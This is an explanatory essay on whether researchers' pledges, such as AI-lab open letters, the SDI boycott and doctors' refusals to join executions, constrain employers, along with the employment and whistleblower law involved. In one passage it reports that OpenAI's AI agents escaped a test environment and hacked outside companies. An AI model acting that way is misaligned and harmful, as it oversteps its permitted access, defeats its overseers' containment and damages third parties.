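# Whether professional pledges by researchers constrain the decisions of their employers

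## What is a professional pledge, and when does it constrain an employer?

A professional pledge is a public commitment by researchers or engineers, as members of a profession, about what their work may be used for. The modern history of these pledges runs from the physicists who built the first atomic bombs in the 1940s, through an academic boycott of missile-defence research in the 1980s, to the staff of frontier AI companies (the firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) in 2026. The signatories nearly always want to influence a decision that belongs to someone else, such as which customers a company accepts, which research a ministry funds, or which weapons a government chooses. People disagree about whether pledges have changed such decisions, partly because they use the word for at least four different things.

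### Four things that people call pledges

An appeal is a petition or open letter whose signatories ask someone else to act but commit to nothing themselves. One example is "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026. Their single request, which the blogger Zvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was that the U.S. government "support an international effort" to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories did not promise to stop training models, and, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they did not ask any company to slow down now.

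A pledge of non-participation is a promise to refuse certain work or money. The standard example dates from 1985, when American science and engineering faculty began to sign a declaration against the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI, or "Star Wars"), President Reagan's programme for a space-based defence against missiles. In the text that the American Physical Society reproduces, the signatories promise "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". A pledge can also be conditional, taking effect only if a stated number of others make the same promise. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, contains a draft of such a pledge for AI staff. If at least N employees at each of the frontier laboratories sign, every signatory will stop advancing AI models for at least K months. The proposal does not specify N or K.

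A code of ethics or an oath, like the Hippocratic oath in medicine, sets out general duties for everyone in a profession. It usually doesn't name a project or employer, so it is easy to swear but hard to apply. For example, a weapons designer and a pacifist can both promise to serve humanity, and each can sincerely believe the other has broken that promise.

An employer commitment is made by the company, laboratory or government body itself. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, ITPro reported, Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. Only management can keep or break such a promise. Employer commitments are relevant here because they are often what the staff wanted.

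Some real documents are hard to classify. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed "Pacing the Frontier" alongside his employees, and an appeal that the employer also signed is poor evidence of pressure on the employer. It is also unclear how public a public commitment has to be. A copy of the launch-day list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows that 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous. Anonymity matters little in an appeal, but it would be a serious defect in a pledge of non-participation, because outsiders cannot hold an unknown person to a refusal.

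### Four tests

A pledge constrains an employer if the employer does something that it would not otherwise have done. Between a signature and any effect on the world there are several places to fail, and four questions pick them out:

1. Did the signatories keep the pledge?
2. Did the employer decide differently because of it?
3. Did the change last?
4. Did the outcome in the world change?

Signatories can keep a pledge to the letter without troubling anyone. In the discussion notes to its case study on petitions, the American Physical Society's *Interface with the Public* raises the example of a new graduate student who lives on a National Science Foundation grant held by a supervisor. The student has no reason to apply for SDI money in the next few years. Is it misleading to forswear it? Whatever the answer, the programme's managers lose nothing by the student's refusal, and a campaign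 with thousands of such signatures could show perfect compliance and no effect. (For an appeal the question of compliance does not even arise, as there is nothing to keep.)

An employer can also give in to its staff and later change course. In June 2018, after a staff protest, Google announced that it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to classify drone video. In April 2026 it announced a classified contract with the Pentagon, according to *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* (HR NEWS). Even if the protest caused the 2018 decision, its effect may not have lasted.

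Even if an employer keeps to its new position for good, the work can move elsewhere. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were then reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had turned down, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. An individual engineer who refuses work faces the same difficulty. It is called replaceability, meaning how easily an employer or customer can get someone else to do the refused work.

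The four questions do not form a strict sequence. A credible threat may change an employer's decision before anyone has refused anything, and a pledge may lead a parliament to cut a programme that the people running it still support. But evidence that a campaign's members kept their word shows little, on its own, about whether the pledge constrained their employer.

### Why it is so hard to credit a pledge

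The hardest of the four questions to settle is whether the employer decided differently *because of* the pledge, since nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

Other pressures were usually at work in the same weeks. Project Maven is the success that people cite most readily. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, mention it in their introduction as a case in which employee protests halted Google's contracts. A research summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* credits both the press coverage and the open letter. In its account, workers leaked information about the project to the press, the press ran the story, and the letter followed. It is hard to see how anyone could know whether the letter would have worked without the coverage, because the staff helped bring about both.

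Sometimes a single event prompts both the staff's protest and the employer's decision. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into outside companies. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week later, and around the same time it emerged that OpenAI had paused some of its training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the pause, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The breach may well have brought in signatures too, in which case the letter and the pause would have coincided even if the letter had no influence.

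A dispute from November 2026, whose outcome is not yet known, presents the same problem. Google had announced that schools that switch off its Gemini AI tools would lose access to its search engine, and hundreds of its workers petitioned against the policy. Mother Jones, in *Google workers tell their employer not to punish schools* (2026), also reported protests in seven cities and discussions of alternative search engines in three of the country's largest school districts. If Google retreats, the petition will look like a success, but the prospect of losing New York, Los Angeles and Chicago as customers would be enough to explain the decision.

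The employer's own account is also weak evidence of whether a pledge changed its decision. Managers who gave in to their staff have a motive to deny it, since admitting it could encourage more petitions, and managers who had already changed their minds may like to look responsive. In April 2018, 50 researchers promised to boycott the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) because they feared that one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) recounts that KAIST soon clarified that it would not work on such weapons. This doesn't show whether the boycott stopped a planned weapons project or only led KAIST to issue a press statement about work it had never planned.

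Some cases offer better evidence that a pledge constrained an employer. Internal documents may show what managers feared at the time, the decision may match an unusual demand point for point, or a similar employer without a pledge may have gone ahead in the same circumstances.

The record of past campaigns is also biased towards success, because visible victories attract journalists and historians, while most letters that managers ignored are forgotten. Research can share this bias. Pi and colleagues examined 43 disputes over AI systems, choosing cases that were well documented and high in impact. They took some candidates from earlier work on institutions' decisions to abandon an algorithm, which by definition had already produced a result. They do not claim that the sample is exhaustive, and it can't support an estimate of the success rate. Yet even in this sample, they found that success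 was often partial, reversible or limited in scope. The record also misses some of the influence researchers have, because an employer who expects a refusal may never propose the work.

### Four routes from a promise to a decision

A pledge is easier to credit with an effect when we can say how it was supposed to work. The most obvious way is by withdrawing labour. If people the employer needs refuse to work, the work slows down or costs more. Belfield analyses this as bargaining power, the ability to hurt the other side for failing to agree, and attributes the early successes of AI researchers partly to the short supply of their skills. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a November 2026 essay, goes further and argues that if a dozen top researchers threaten to leave, the company will want to negotiate whatever the law says. That seems right for top researchers, but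 it is much less clear for a junior engineer, or for any field in which the funder has many applicants waiting. A conditional pledge is an attempt to fix one weakness of this approach, which is that the first person to walk out takes the whole loss and achieves almost nothing alone.

A pledge can also work through publicity. Refusing to do the work sends a signal to politicians or customers, which can succeed even if the employer fills every vacancy. In the Star Wars pledge, signatories said they also hoped to persuade the public and Congress to drop the programme. The Cornell physicist David Mermin argued in *Physics Today* in 1985 that every application for SDI money would convey an implicit scientific endorsement to Congress, whatever disclaimers came with it, so refusing the money withheld that endorsement. In *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*, published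 in the *Los Angeles Times* a year later, both supporters and opponents said the refusals were unlikely to cripple the research, but critics still hoped they would slow its funding. Even the signature of a graduate student who gives up nothing by signing can help in this way, at least until politicians ask how many of the signatories had ever wanted the money. As for customers, Belfield argues that firms which sell to consumers are more exposed to public sentiment than firms which sell to other businesses.

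Third, an institution can adopt the pledge as its own rule. The Scientist's *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military* reports that members of the American Mathematical Society voted that the society "will lend no support to the Star Wars program" and that nobody representing it should seek Star Wars funding. Such a rule applies even to people who never signed a pledge, and it can remain in force after the signers lose interest. Whom it covers depends on the wording. The mathematicians' resolution covered people acting for the society, so members could still apply for funding on their own behalf. A company's rule has another weakness, because the managers who adopt it can generally rewrite it.

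The last route is legal protection for those who refuse, which does not stop the work but may lead more people to refuse by reducing the risk to them. UNESCO's *Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers* (2018), which member states adopted in 2017, includes a right to withdraw from a project on grounds of conscience where the research undermines human welfare, dignity or human rights, and calls for protection from retribution. The Recommendation is not law, as IYBSSD2022 notes. Employees can also seek this protection by contract. Staff at Google DeepMind in London were about to vote on a union in December 2026, and *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported that the organisers wanted a collective agreement with a right to refuse certain projects for ethical reasons. In the United States, employment is usually at-will by default, so either side may end it at any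 time for any lawful reason. Labour law makes an exception for joint action by employees over working conditions, known as concerted activity, whether or not they have a union. Staff who strike over a matter with no bearing on the workplace lose this protection against dismissal, as Astral Codex Ten concedes, and must rely on how badly the company needs them.

### Who is the employer?

A company's management assigns work to its staff and can dismiss those who refuse to do it. A university pays its professors' salaries, but a ministry or agency pays for their research, and a professor who declines to apply for a grant disobeys nobody. The campaign against Star Wars drew in both kinds of signatory. Thompson, Lawler and colleagues (1985) signed *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985* as university computer scientists, while a petition drive in March 1986 took place at AT&T, the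 telephone company. Signing could put an AT&T engineer at odds with his own management, but a Berkeley professor only with an outside funder.

A funder can penalize researchers for their views even if it does not employ them. At his confirmation hearing, Donald Hicks, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research, told a Senate committee that he was not keen to see department money go to people who spoke out against its aims, "even for basic research" (Physics Today, 1986). If the department acted on this view, a tenured professor would keep his job, but his laboratory could lose income, including money for work unrelated to missiles.

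Civil servants and government laboratory staff have the fewest parties to appeal to, because the state employs them, funds the project and uses the result. For their pledge to work, they have to persuade the government itself or a legislature that controls its budget.

To cover this variety, UNESCO addressed everyone who may "employ, fund, govern, or guide" researchers. A similarly broad definition of "employer", as anyone who can assign the work, pay for it or stop it, suits the history of pledges. The definition affects whether a particular pledge counts as successful. The physicists' pledge would have succeeded if their refusal had led Congress to cut the SDI budget, even if no university had changed its policy. But the Pentagon could still have spent the money at weapons laboratories and defence contractors if every university had turned it away.

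## Does the law oblige an employer to respect a researcher's refusal?

The law usually does not oblige an employer to respect a researcher's refusal. An American employer can in most cases dismiss a researcher who refuses assigned work, unless the work would have broken the law or a similarly definite public rule. German law gives objectors more protection by requiring the employer to weigh a genuine conflict of conscience, but the employer can still give the work to a colleague.

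### Why a pledge does not bind the employer

Researchers' pledges do not bind their employer as a contract, because the employer has not agreed to them. Each signatory's employment contract usually describes the job in broad terms and leaves daily assignments to management. Signing a pledge of non-participation does not change the work an engineer owes the company. A member of the public generally could not sue an engineer who signed a pledge and then did the work anyway.

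An employer can choose to take on a legal duty to respect refusals. In *Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche* (1985), New Jersey's highest court held that promises of job security in a company manual can be enforceable unless the manual carries a prominent disclaimer. A collective agreement with a right to refuse certain projects, like the one that organisers at Google DeepMind wanted, would be a firmer commitment. Both depend on a promise by the employer, and few researchers' pledges come with one.

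Without such a promise, most American researchers are employed at will, so their employer can dismiss them without a good reason. The same default applied to three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed. Statutes forbid dismissal for some reasons, such as race or union membership, and judges in many states have added an exception for dismissals that violate public policy.

The judges who created this exception mostly had in mind employees who refused to break the law. The Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980) surveys the early cases. A Californian who refused to give false answers to a legislative committee could sue, and so could an X-ray technician who refused to perform a procedure she could not legally perform. A US Steel salesman who told his managers that a new product was dangerous could not sue, because the Pennsylvania court saw only a dispute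 over the product's merits. Some states rejected the exception altogether. An Alabama court ruled against a hospital employee who alleged that she was fired for refusing to falsify medical records.

A researcher who objects to a lawful project is in much the same legal position as the salesman. Pierce's case tested whether belonging to a profession with its own ethics changes that.

### The physician who would not continue a drug study

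Grace Pierce, a medical doctor, joined Ortho Pharmaceutical in 1971 and became one of its research directors two years later. She had signed a secrecy agreement but no contract for a fixed term. In the spring of 1975 she was the only medical doctor on a team developing loperamide, a liquid drug for diarrhoea in infants, children and elderly people. The proposed formula contained saccharin, and researchers disagreed at the time about whether it caused cancer. The team agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States. A version with less saccharin might have taken about three months to develop. Then, apparently after a directive from the marketing division, everyone except Pierce decided to go ahead with the original.

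The team's next step was to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test the drug on people. Pierce objected to making the request. On 9 May she told her supervisor, Samuel Pasquale, that continuing would violate the Hippocratic oath as she understood it. He took her off the project and invited her to choose another. Her salary would have stayed the same, but after a meeting in June she concluded that the company was demoting her. She resigned and sued.

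Ortho asked the courts to dismiss the claim without a trial. The trial judge agreed, but an appeal court ordered a full trial, and the Supreme Court of New Jersey then had to decide whether the claim needed one. For this purpose, it assumed that she had lost her job only because of the dispute over loperamide.

The court accepted much of Pierce's legal argument. It held for the first time that an at-will employee can sue over a dismissal contrary to "a clear mandate of public policy". Such a mandate can come from legislation, regulations or earlier judgments, and "in certain instances" from a professional code of ethics. The judges also accepted that a professional's duties may oblige her to decline work that her employer requires. But a code that serves only the profession's own interests would probably not establish such a mandate, and an employee's personal morals never establish one.

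Pierce lost on the facts. The oath's promise never to do harm was too general to forbid laboratory work and paperwork on a drug that could not reach a patient until the FDA agreed. Pierce had also testified that saccharin was controversial, not that it was dangerous, and her lawyer conceded that she would offer no expert evidence of danger. The majority saw this as a difference of medical opinion and feared "chaos" if a single doctor's conscience could decide whether a project continued. They wrote that an employee who answers a call of conscience "should recognize that other employees and their employer might heed a ...".

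Justice Pashman, who dissented, accepted the new rule but thought Pierce should have had her trial. He pointed to written codes far more specific than the oath, including the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki and the American Medical Association's guidelines on clinical research. Under several of them, doctors should stop research on people when they judge the hazards too great. The majority answered that Pierce had not relied on any of these codes, and that nobody was about to test the drug on people.

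*Pierce* leaves open whether the law would protect a researcher who refused because of a precise rule in a recognised code. A typical pledge is unlikely to provide that protection. A pledge against one weapons programme is more specific than the Hippocratic oath, but its signatories wrote it themselves, and no legislature or professional body has adopted it. A court following *Pierce* would probably treat it as personal morality that many people share.

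New Jersey's legislature later enacted a similar rule in the Conscientious Employee Protection Act of 1986. It protects employees who refuse to take part in what they reasonably believe is illegal, fraudulent, or incompatible with a clear mandate of public policy on health, safety or the environment. The public policy ground can reach quite far. Mobil dismissed a toxicologist, Myron Mehlman, after he told managers of its Japanese subsidiary that their petrol contained too much benzene, and in 1998 the state's highest court upheld a jury's verdict in his favour. Unlike Pierce, Mehlman could point to well-documented dangers and published limits.

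Other researchers have struggled to get past the first step. Knoll Pharmaceuticals dismissed its director of cardiovascular research in March 1989, three months after he started, and he sued under *Pierce*. According to the judgment on Justia, both sides agreed that the judge should first decide whether the company's conduct had violated any clear mandate of public policy. A claim of this kind can end there, before a jury hears why the company dismissed the employee.

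### The doctors who linked a drug to nuclear war

A German dispute of the 1980s began in a similar way. Doctors in the research department of a German subsidiary of Beecham, the drug company, refused to work on a compound that suppresses vomiting. The company presented it as a medicine for cancer patients, but had noted in an internal document that the market would be considerably larger if the compound also worked against radiation sickness, including that caused by nuclear war. The doctors feared that armies would use it to keep irradiated soldiers fighting, and did not want to help make nuclear war seem manageable. The company dismissed them, and the lower courts sided with the company.

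In its decision of 24 May 1989 (2 AZR 285/88), Germany's Federal Labour Court held that an employer's duty to choose an employee's tasks fairly, within the limits of the contract, rules out assigning work that puts the employee in an avoidable conflict of conscience. German law has no general at-will rule, and an established employee of all but the smallest firms can challenge a dismissal as socially unjustified. Judges check that the conflict is real and serious, but not whether the employee's moral view is right. In New Jersey, Pierce lost partly because her supervisor was entitled to read the oath differently, but his reading would not have mattered under the German test.

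If the conflict is real, the court weighs it against the employer's interests. The judges ask whether the employee should have expected such work when taking the job, whether the employer needs this particular person to do it, and whether many more such conflicts are likely. The Federal Labour Court set aside the judgment against the doctors and sent the case back for the facts to be re-examined. The doctors' victory was limited, because an employer that may not insist on the work can still dismiss the objector, with notice and without alleging misconduct, if it has no other suitable job to offer.

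Kort (1990) filed *Anmerkung zum Urteil des BAG vom 24.05.1989*, his commentary on the ruling, under conscience and protection from dismissal. That describes the ruling's reach fairly, because nobody had asked the court to decide whether Beecham could develop the compound. Other researchers continued the work, and in the early 1990s the compound came on the market as granisetron, a drug used to prevent nausea in cancer patients. On the four tests, the doctors kept to their refusal and gained something for themselves and later objectors, but the company's decision about the drug stayed the same.

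An employer can still win easily under this test, as a dispute over a Munich tram shows. The city's transport company had covered the tram with camouflage-coloured advertising and a recruiting slogan for the German armed forces. A driver whom the state had recognised as a conscientious objector in 1993 refused to drive it. In *Verpflichtung eines Arbeitnehmers zum Fahren einer "Bundeswehrtram"* (2026), the Arbeitsgericht München, the city's labour court, accepted that driving the tram would cause him a real conflict of conscience. It cited the 1989 decision for the balancing test, which considers how severe the intrusion is, how likely it is to happen again, and what limits on his freedom an employee accepts by signing a contract. The court ruled for the company, reasoning that advertising is far removed from bearing arms and touches only the edge of a pacifist's conscience, and that the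 driver had been assigned this tram only once in 21 months. An appeal is pending.

The Arbeitsgericht München found that excusing one driver would have been a manageable nuisance, but that the company would then have had to treat its roughly 5,000 other employees equally. Two more drivers had already raised the same objection. By that reasoning, each new signature on a pledge makes it harder for the employer to excuse everyone and so weakens every signatory's legal claim, although it strengthens their bargaining position. A scientist assigned full-time to a weapon would have a better case than the driver, since the intrusion would be both central and constant.

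Witschen, in *Restriktive Auslegungen des Rechts auf Gewissensfreiheit*, found it surprising that German courts had so seldom applied freedom of conscience beyond refusals of military service, since the constitution guarantees it without any express limit. In a 2002 case reproduced by Lexploria, the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear a man who complained that the labour courts had infringed his freedom of conscience by upholding his dismissal.

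### When employees protest together

American labour law, by contrast, protects employees who act together for their mutual benefit at work, whether or not they are acting on conscience. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 calls this "concerted activity". In the standard example, a group of machinists in Baltimore who had no union walked out of a bitterly cold workshop in 1959, and their employer dismissed them. The Supreme Court ruled in *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962) that the employer had to take them back.

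Many senior researchers fall outside the Act because it excludes supervisors. A supervisor is anyone with the authority to use independent judgment in hiring, dismissing, disciplining or assigning work to other employees, or in effectively recommending such steps. Job title does not decide this, so a "research lead" who only gives technical advice may be an ordinary employee, while a scientist with a modest title who assigns the team's work may be a supervisor. The courts also exclude managerial employees, who shape and carry out the employer's policy. On this ground, the Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980) that the professors of a private university, who largely ran its academic affairs, had no right to bargain under the Act. Perversely, the Act often does not cover the pledge signers whose departure would hurt a laboratory most.

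Government scientists are outside the Act too. Other statutes give federal employees some rights to organise but forbid them to strike.

Whether the law protects a protest depends on its subject as well as on who makes it. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that employees may appeal to the public or to lawmakers about matters beyond their own workplace, such as the minimum wage. It added that the law stops protecting such appeals when their connection with the employees' interests as employees becomes too thin. A protest about a product's effect on the world can easily lack a close enough connection. AI staff who complain that a release schedule forces them to work dangerous hours are objecting to their working conditions. If they warn instead that the model could help someone build a weapon, their concern is everyone's safety, and their employer can argue that this has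 nothing to do with their jobs.

An employee who publicly attacks the employer's product also risks being lawfully dismissed. During a contract dispute at a television station in Charlotte, technicians handed out leaflets that accused the station of treating the city as second-class and offering it poor programmes. The leaflets did not mention the dispute. In *NLRB v. Electrical Workers* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld the technicians' dismissal because it considered the leaflets disloyal to the employer and not part of the labour dispute.

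Employees often mix complaints about company policy with complaints about working conditions, which makes the legal outcome hard to predict. In 2020 Amazon dismissed two designers who had criticised its climate policy and spoken up for its warehouse workers during the pandemic. The regional office of the labour board found merit in their claim that the dismissals were illegal. Amazon settled in 2021, so no judge ruled on which parts of their criticism the law protected.

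Most pledges of non-participation commit researchers to refusing certain tasks while they keep working and drawing their salaries. The Act generally does not protect this kind of refusal, which the labour board treats as an unprotected partial strike. It does protect a full strike, in which employees stop work altogether and give up their pay. A group that wants the Act's protection would therefore do better to walk out entirely, but even then the company could hire permanent replacements, unless the strike was over the company's own violations of labour law.

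Safety law lets employees refuse a particular task only if the danger is to themselves. Under federal workplace rules, employees may refuse a job that they reasonably believe will expose them to death or serious injury when there is no time to call in an inspector. A chemist can use this rule to refuse to work with a faulty fume hood, but not to refuse to work on a product because it might harm the public.

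### Protection for warning the public

The law has changed faster for researchers who want to tell someone about a project they cannot stop, partly because of a scandal at OpenAI. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that the company had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring without signing, said the equity at stake was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Within days of the report, Sam Altman apologised, and the company told former staff that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms or cancel their equity.

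On 4 June thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, set up an anonymous way of reporting risks to the board and to regulators, support a culture of open criticism, and not retaliate against staff who go public after other channels have failed. They also explained that existing law was of little use to them because ordinary whistleblower rules mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were not illegal.

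OpenAI dropped its exit terms before the letter appeared, so the letter cannot have caused that decision. Piper's article and Kokotajlo's refusal to sign are more likely causes.

California has since turned parts of the letter into law through its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The Act forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting that the company has violated the Act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the person who made a report on the investigation.

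The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices something is not covered. The report has to go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act on it. A letter to a newspaper or a signature on a public pledge doesn't qualify.

Separate federal statutes protect people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud or fraud on a government contract. Securities and Exchange Commission rules also forbid companies to obstruct reports to the commission, and in July 2024 whistleblowers asked it to investigate OpenAI's agreements on that basis. None of these protections fits an employee who has discovered a dangerous but lawful property of a model. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced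 in May 2025, was meant to protect reports of serious dangers from AI as well as reports of illegal conduct.

The European Union adopted a general whistleblower directive in 2019, and from August 2026 its AI Act extends the directive to reports of violations of the Act. An employer may not dismiss someone for reporting a violation internally or to an authority, and if it does dismiss them, it must prove that it had another reason. Unlike SB 53, the directive also protects some disclosures to the public, for instance when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. But it covers only reports of breaches of EU law, so it does not protect an employee who reports a lawful system because they think it is immoral.

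None of these disclosure rules gives staff a general right to refuse work. SB 53 protects an employee who reports a danger to the attorney general, but it does not protect a refusal to continue working on the model. California's labour code protects employees who refuse to take part in an activity only when that activity would violate a statute or regulation. Most professional pledges concern work that the law allows, so a researcher who refuses work to honour a pledge would usually fall outside that protection.

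### What the law changes

Legal protection mostly changes the consequences of a refusal for the person who makes it. Damages, reinstatement and a transfer to another project all make refusing less frightening, so more people may refuse. This could matter a great deal to a campaign that depends on many people taking part, and it is part of the case for organising AI staff. But legal protection affects the employer's decision only through these extra refusals, and the employer can respond by finding people who do not object.

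The remedies also come late. Pierce left Ortho in June 1975, and her case ended in July 1980. If she had won, she would have received money, and the company could have kept developing the drug without her.

The law does stop a project that is itself illegal. The judges in *Pierce* noted that the case would have been "far different" if the FDA had turned down the formula and Ortho had insisted on giving it to patients anyway. Pierce might well have won that case, but the FDA's rule would have bound Ortho whether or not any doctor refused.

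## Do pledges bind more when a profession can punish its members?

The threat of losing a licence makes professionals more willing to refuse work, and employers take that threat more seriously than a signed pledge. American doctors who refused to take part in executions helped to halt them in two states, and the Pentagon withdrew psychologists from detainee work at Guantánamo Bay because of their association's rules. But governments could often replace the people who refused, or change the law. Most engineers and programmers can ignore their codes of ethics without losing the right to work.

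How severely a profession can punish its members depends on who enforces the rule. A state licensing board can take away a doctor's right to practise. A certifying board, usually private, vouches for a specialist's training. A doctor who loses its certificate keeps her licence, but hospitals may not hire her. A professional association can only expel a member, who can usually keep working. An association's rule therefore threatens someone's livelihood only if a licensing board, a certifying board or an employer adopts it.

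### Doctors and executions

American doctors have had a rule against taking part in executions since 1980, according to American Medical News (2004). It leaves each doctor free to support or oppose the death penalty. The current version, the American Medical Association's *Capital Punishment* (2022), forbids doctors to choose injection sites, start intravenous lines, prescribe or prepare the drugs, monitor the prisoner's vital signs, advise the execution team, or attend as a physician. A doctor may certify the death once someone else has declared it, and may give a tranquilliser to a prisoner who asks for one while waiting. Such a detailed list is hard to read in two ways, unlike the Hippocratic oath, which Grace Pierce's supervisor could read differently from her.

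The best-known test of the rule came in California, which was due to execute Michael Morales at San Quentin prison on 21 February 2006. The state then used three drugs: a sedative, a drug that paralyses the muscles, and a drug that stops the heart. If the sedative failed, a prisoner could suffer severe pain without being able to show it, and state records suggested that at least six earlier prisoners might have been conscious when they received the second drug. A week before the execution date, federal judge Jeremy Fogel told the state either to choose drugs that avoided this problem or to have a medical expert check that Morales was unconscious. Human Rights Watch reported that California first proposed the prison warden as the expert and that Fogel rejected him. The state then hired two anaesthesiologists.

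These two doctors had agreed to monitor Morales during his execution, although the medical association's rule already forbade this. They changed their minds only when an appeal court's opinion suggested that they might have to intervene personally if he woke up or showed pain. They withdrew hours before the execution, calling what the state now wanted "ethically unacceptable", according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Twenty Years Since the Last Scheduled Execution in California*. Prison officials then looked for a doctor, nurse or other licensed professional to inject a fatal dose of the sedative but found nobody, according to the Associated Press' *California delays execution*.

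The refusals clearly caused the postponement in February 2006, but they do much less to explain why California has not executed anyone in the twenty years since. In December 2006 Fogel found that the state's execution method risked unconstitutional suffering, and in 2019 Governor Gavin Newsom declared a moratorium.

The Californian doctors also had little reason to fear for their licences. Only North Carolina's medical board ever adopted a policy under which doctors could be punished for breaking the association's rule, according to American Medical News (2009). State law there required a doctor to be present at executions, and in January 2007 the board announced that it might discipline any doctor who did more than attend. But the prison service's new protocol required a doctor to monitor the prisoner's vital functions and alert the warden to signs of undue pain.

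The warden, Marvin Polk, swore in an affidavit that every doctor he had asked, including some who already worked for the prison service, refused to risk discipline. On 6 March the state told a court that it could not execute Allen Holman on 9 March because no doctor would take part, and the court cancelled the execution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

This is some of the best evidence that the threat of punishment matters. North Carolina had executed a prisoner as recently as August 2006, when the medical association's rule was already 26 years old. The difference by March was the board's policy. Still, Polk was helping the state sue the board, so he had an interest in presenting the board as the obstacle. A prison doctor who disliked executions might also have found it easier to blame the board than to tell the warden his own opinion.

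In May 2009 the Supreme Court of North Carolina ruled for the state by four votes to three. It held in *North Carolina Dept. of Correction v. North Carolina Medical Bd* that the board could not discipline doctors merely for taking part in executions. A 1909 statute required the prison physician to be "present", and the majority thought it absurd that the legislature had wanted a doctor there who did nothing medical. The majority said that allowing the board's policy to stand would "elevate the created Medical Board over the creator General Assembly". Justice Hudson, dissenting, replied that the board had expressly allowed doctors to be present, and that the legislature had given it broad power to punish unethical conduct.

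The ruling exposes a weakness in any profession's power over licences. A licensing board gets its authority from the state, so it cannot easily obstruct the state when the state is also the employer. North Carolina still did not resume executions, but the Clearinghouse attributes this to unrelated reasons. The UNC School of Government described separate disputes over the injection method and over who had to approve the new protocol.

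From February 2010, the American Board of Anesthesiology, a private body, could revoke the certificate of any anaesthesiologist who took part in a lethal injection, according to its *Anesthesiologists and Capital Punishment* (2014). The American Society of Anesthesiologists, the specialty's professional society, only "strongly discourages" taking part, according to its *Statement on Physician Nonparticipation in Legally Authorized Executions*. Anaesthesiologists without a certificate could not work in most hospitals, KHN's *Anesthesiologist Group To Decertify Physicians Who Help With Lethal Injections* noted. One anaesthesiologist said of the policy, "It sure will deter me", according to BioEdge. But the board can only punish people it can identify, and states keep the members of their execution teams secret. Watching America's *Anesthesiologists Prohibited from Taking Part in Executions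 in the United States* reported that the policy had been in force for nine executions without any sanctions.

### How states worked around the doctors

States mostly responded by giving the work to people with less training. North Carolina's 2007 protocol already allowed nurses, physician assistants and paramedics to insert the intravenous lines and give the drugs. Kentucky used a phlebotomist (a technician who draws blood) and an emergency medical technician. Prisoners there argued that only an anaesthesiologist could reliably tell whether the sedative had worked. In *Baze v. Rees* (2008), the US Supreme Court upheld Kentucky's method. The judges behind the lead opinion rejected the prisoners' argument partly because state law and the profession's own guidelines barred anaesthesiologists from taking part in executions, so demanding one amounted to an argument against the whole procedure.

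Legislatures also changed the rules. Georgia law forbids challenging a doctor's licence because the doctor took part in an execution. In 2015 North Carolina's legislature allowed other medical professionals to monitor the prisoner, so a doctor was needed only to pronounce death.

Some doctors were willing to help with executions. *Lethal Injection and Physicians* (Black and Sade, 2007) argued that taking part is plainly unethical, but acknowledged that some doctors who had done it believed they were preventing needless pain. Their argument is serious, because if the execution will happen anyway, a competent doctor could spare the prisoner agony, and a profession that forbids this protects its own integrity partly by leaving the prisoner at greater risk of suffering. The counterargument is that medical help makes executions look humane, which makes them easier to continue.

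Judged by the four tests, the refusals changed what particular states did, and in California the change lasted, with help from the courts. But the refusals did not end lethal injection nationally. In 2009, the year after *Baze*, American states executed 52 people, 51 of them by lethal injection.

### Psychologists at Guantánamo

After the attacks of September 2001, the US military and the CIA used psychologists in their harsh interrogation programmes. The Justice Department argued that the methods were lawful partly because health professionals, including psychologists, were monitoring them.

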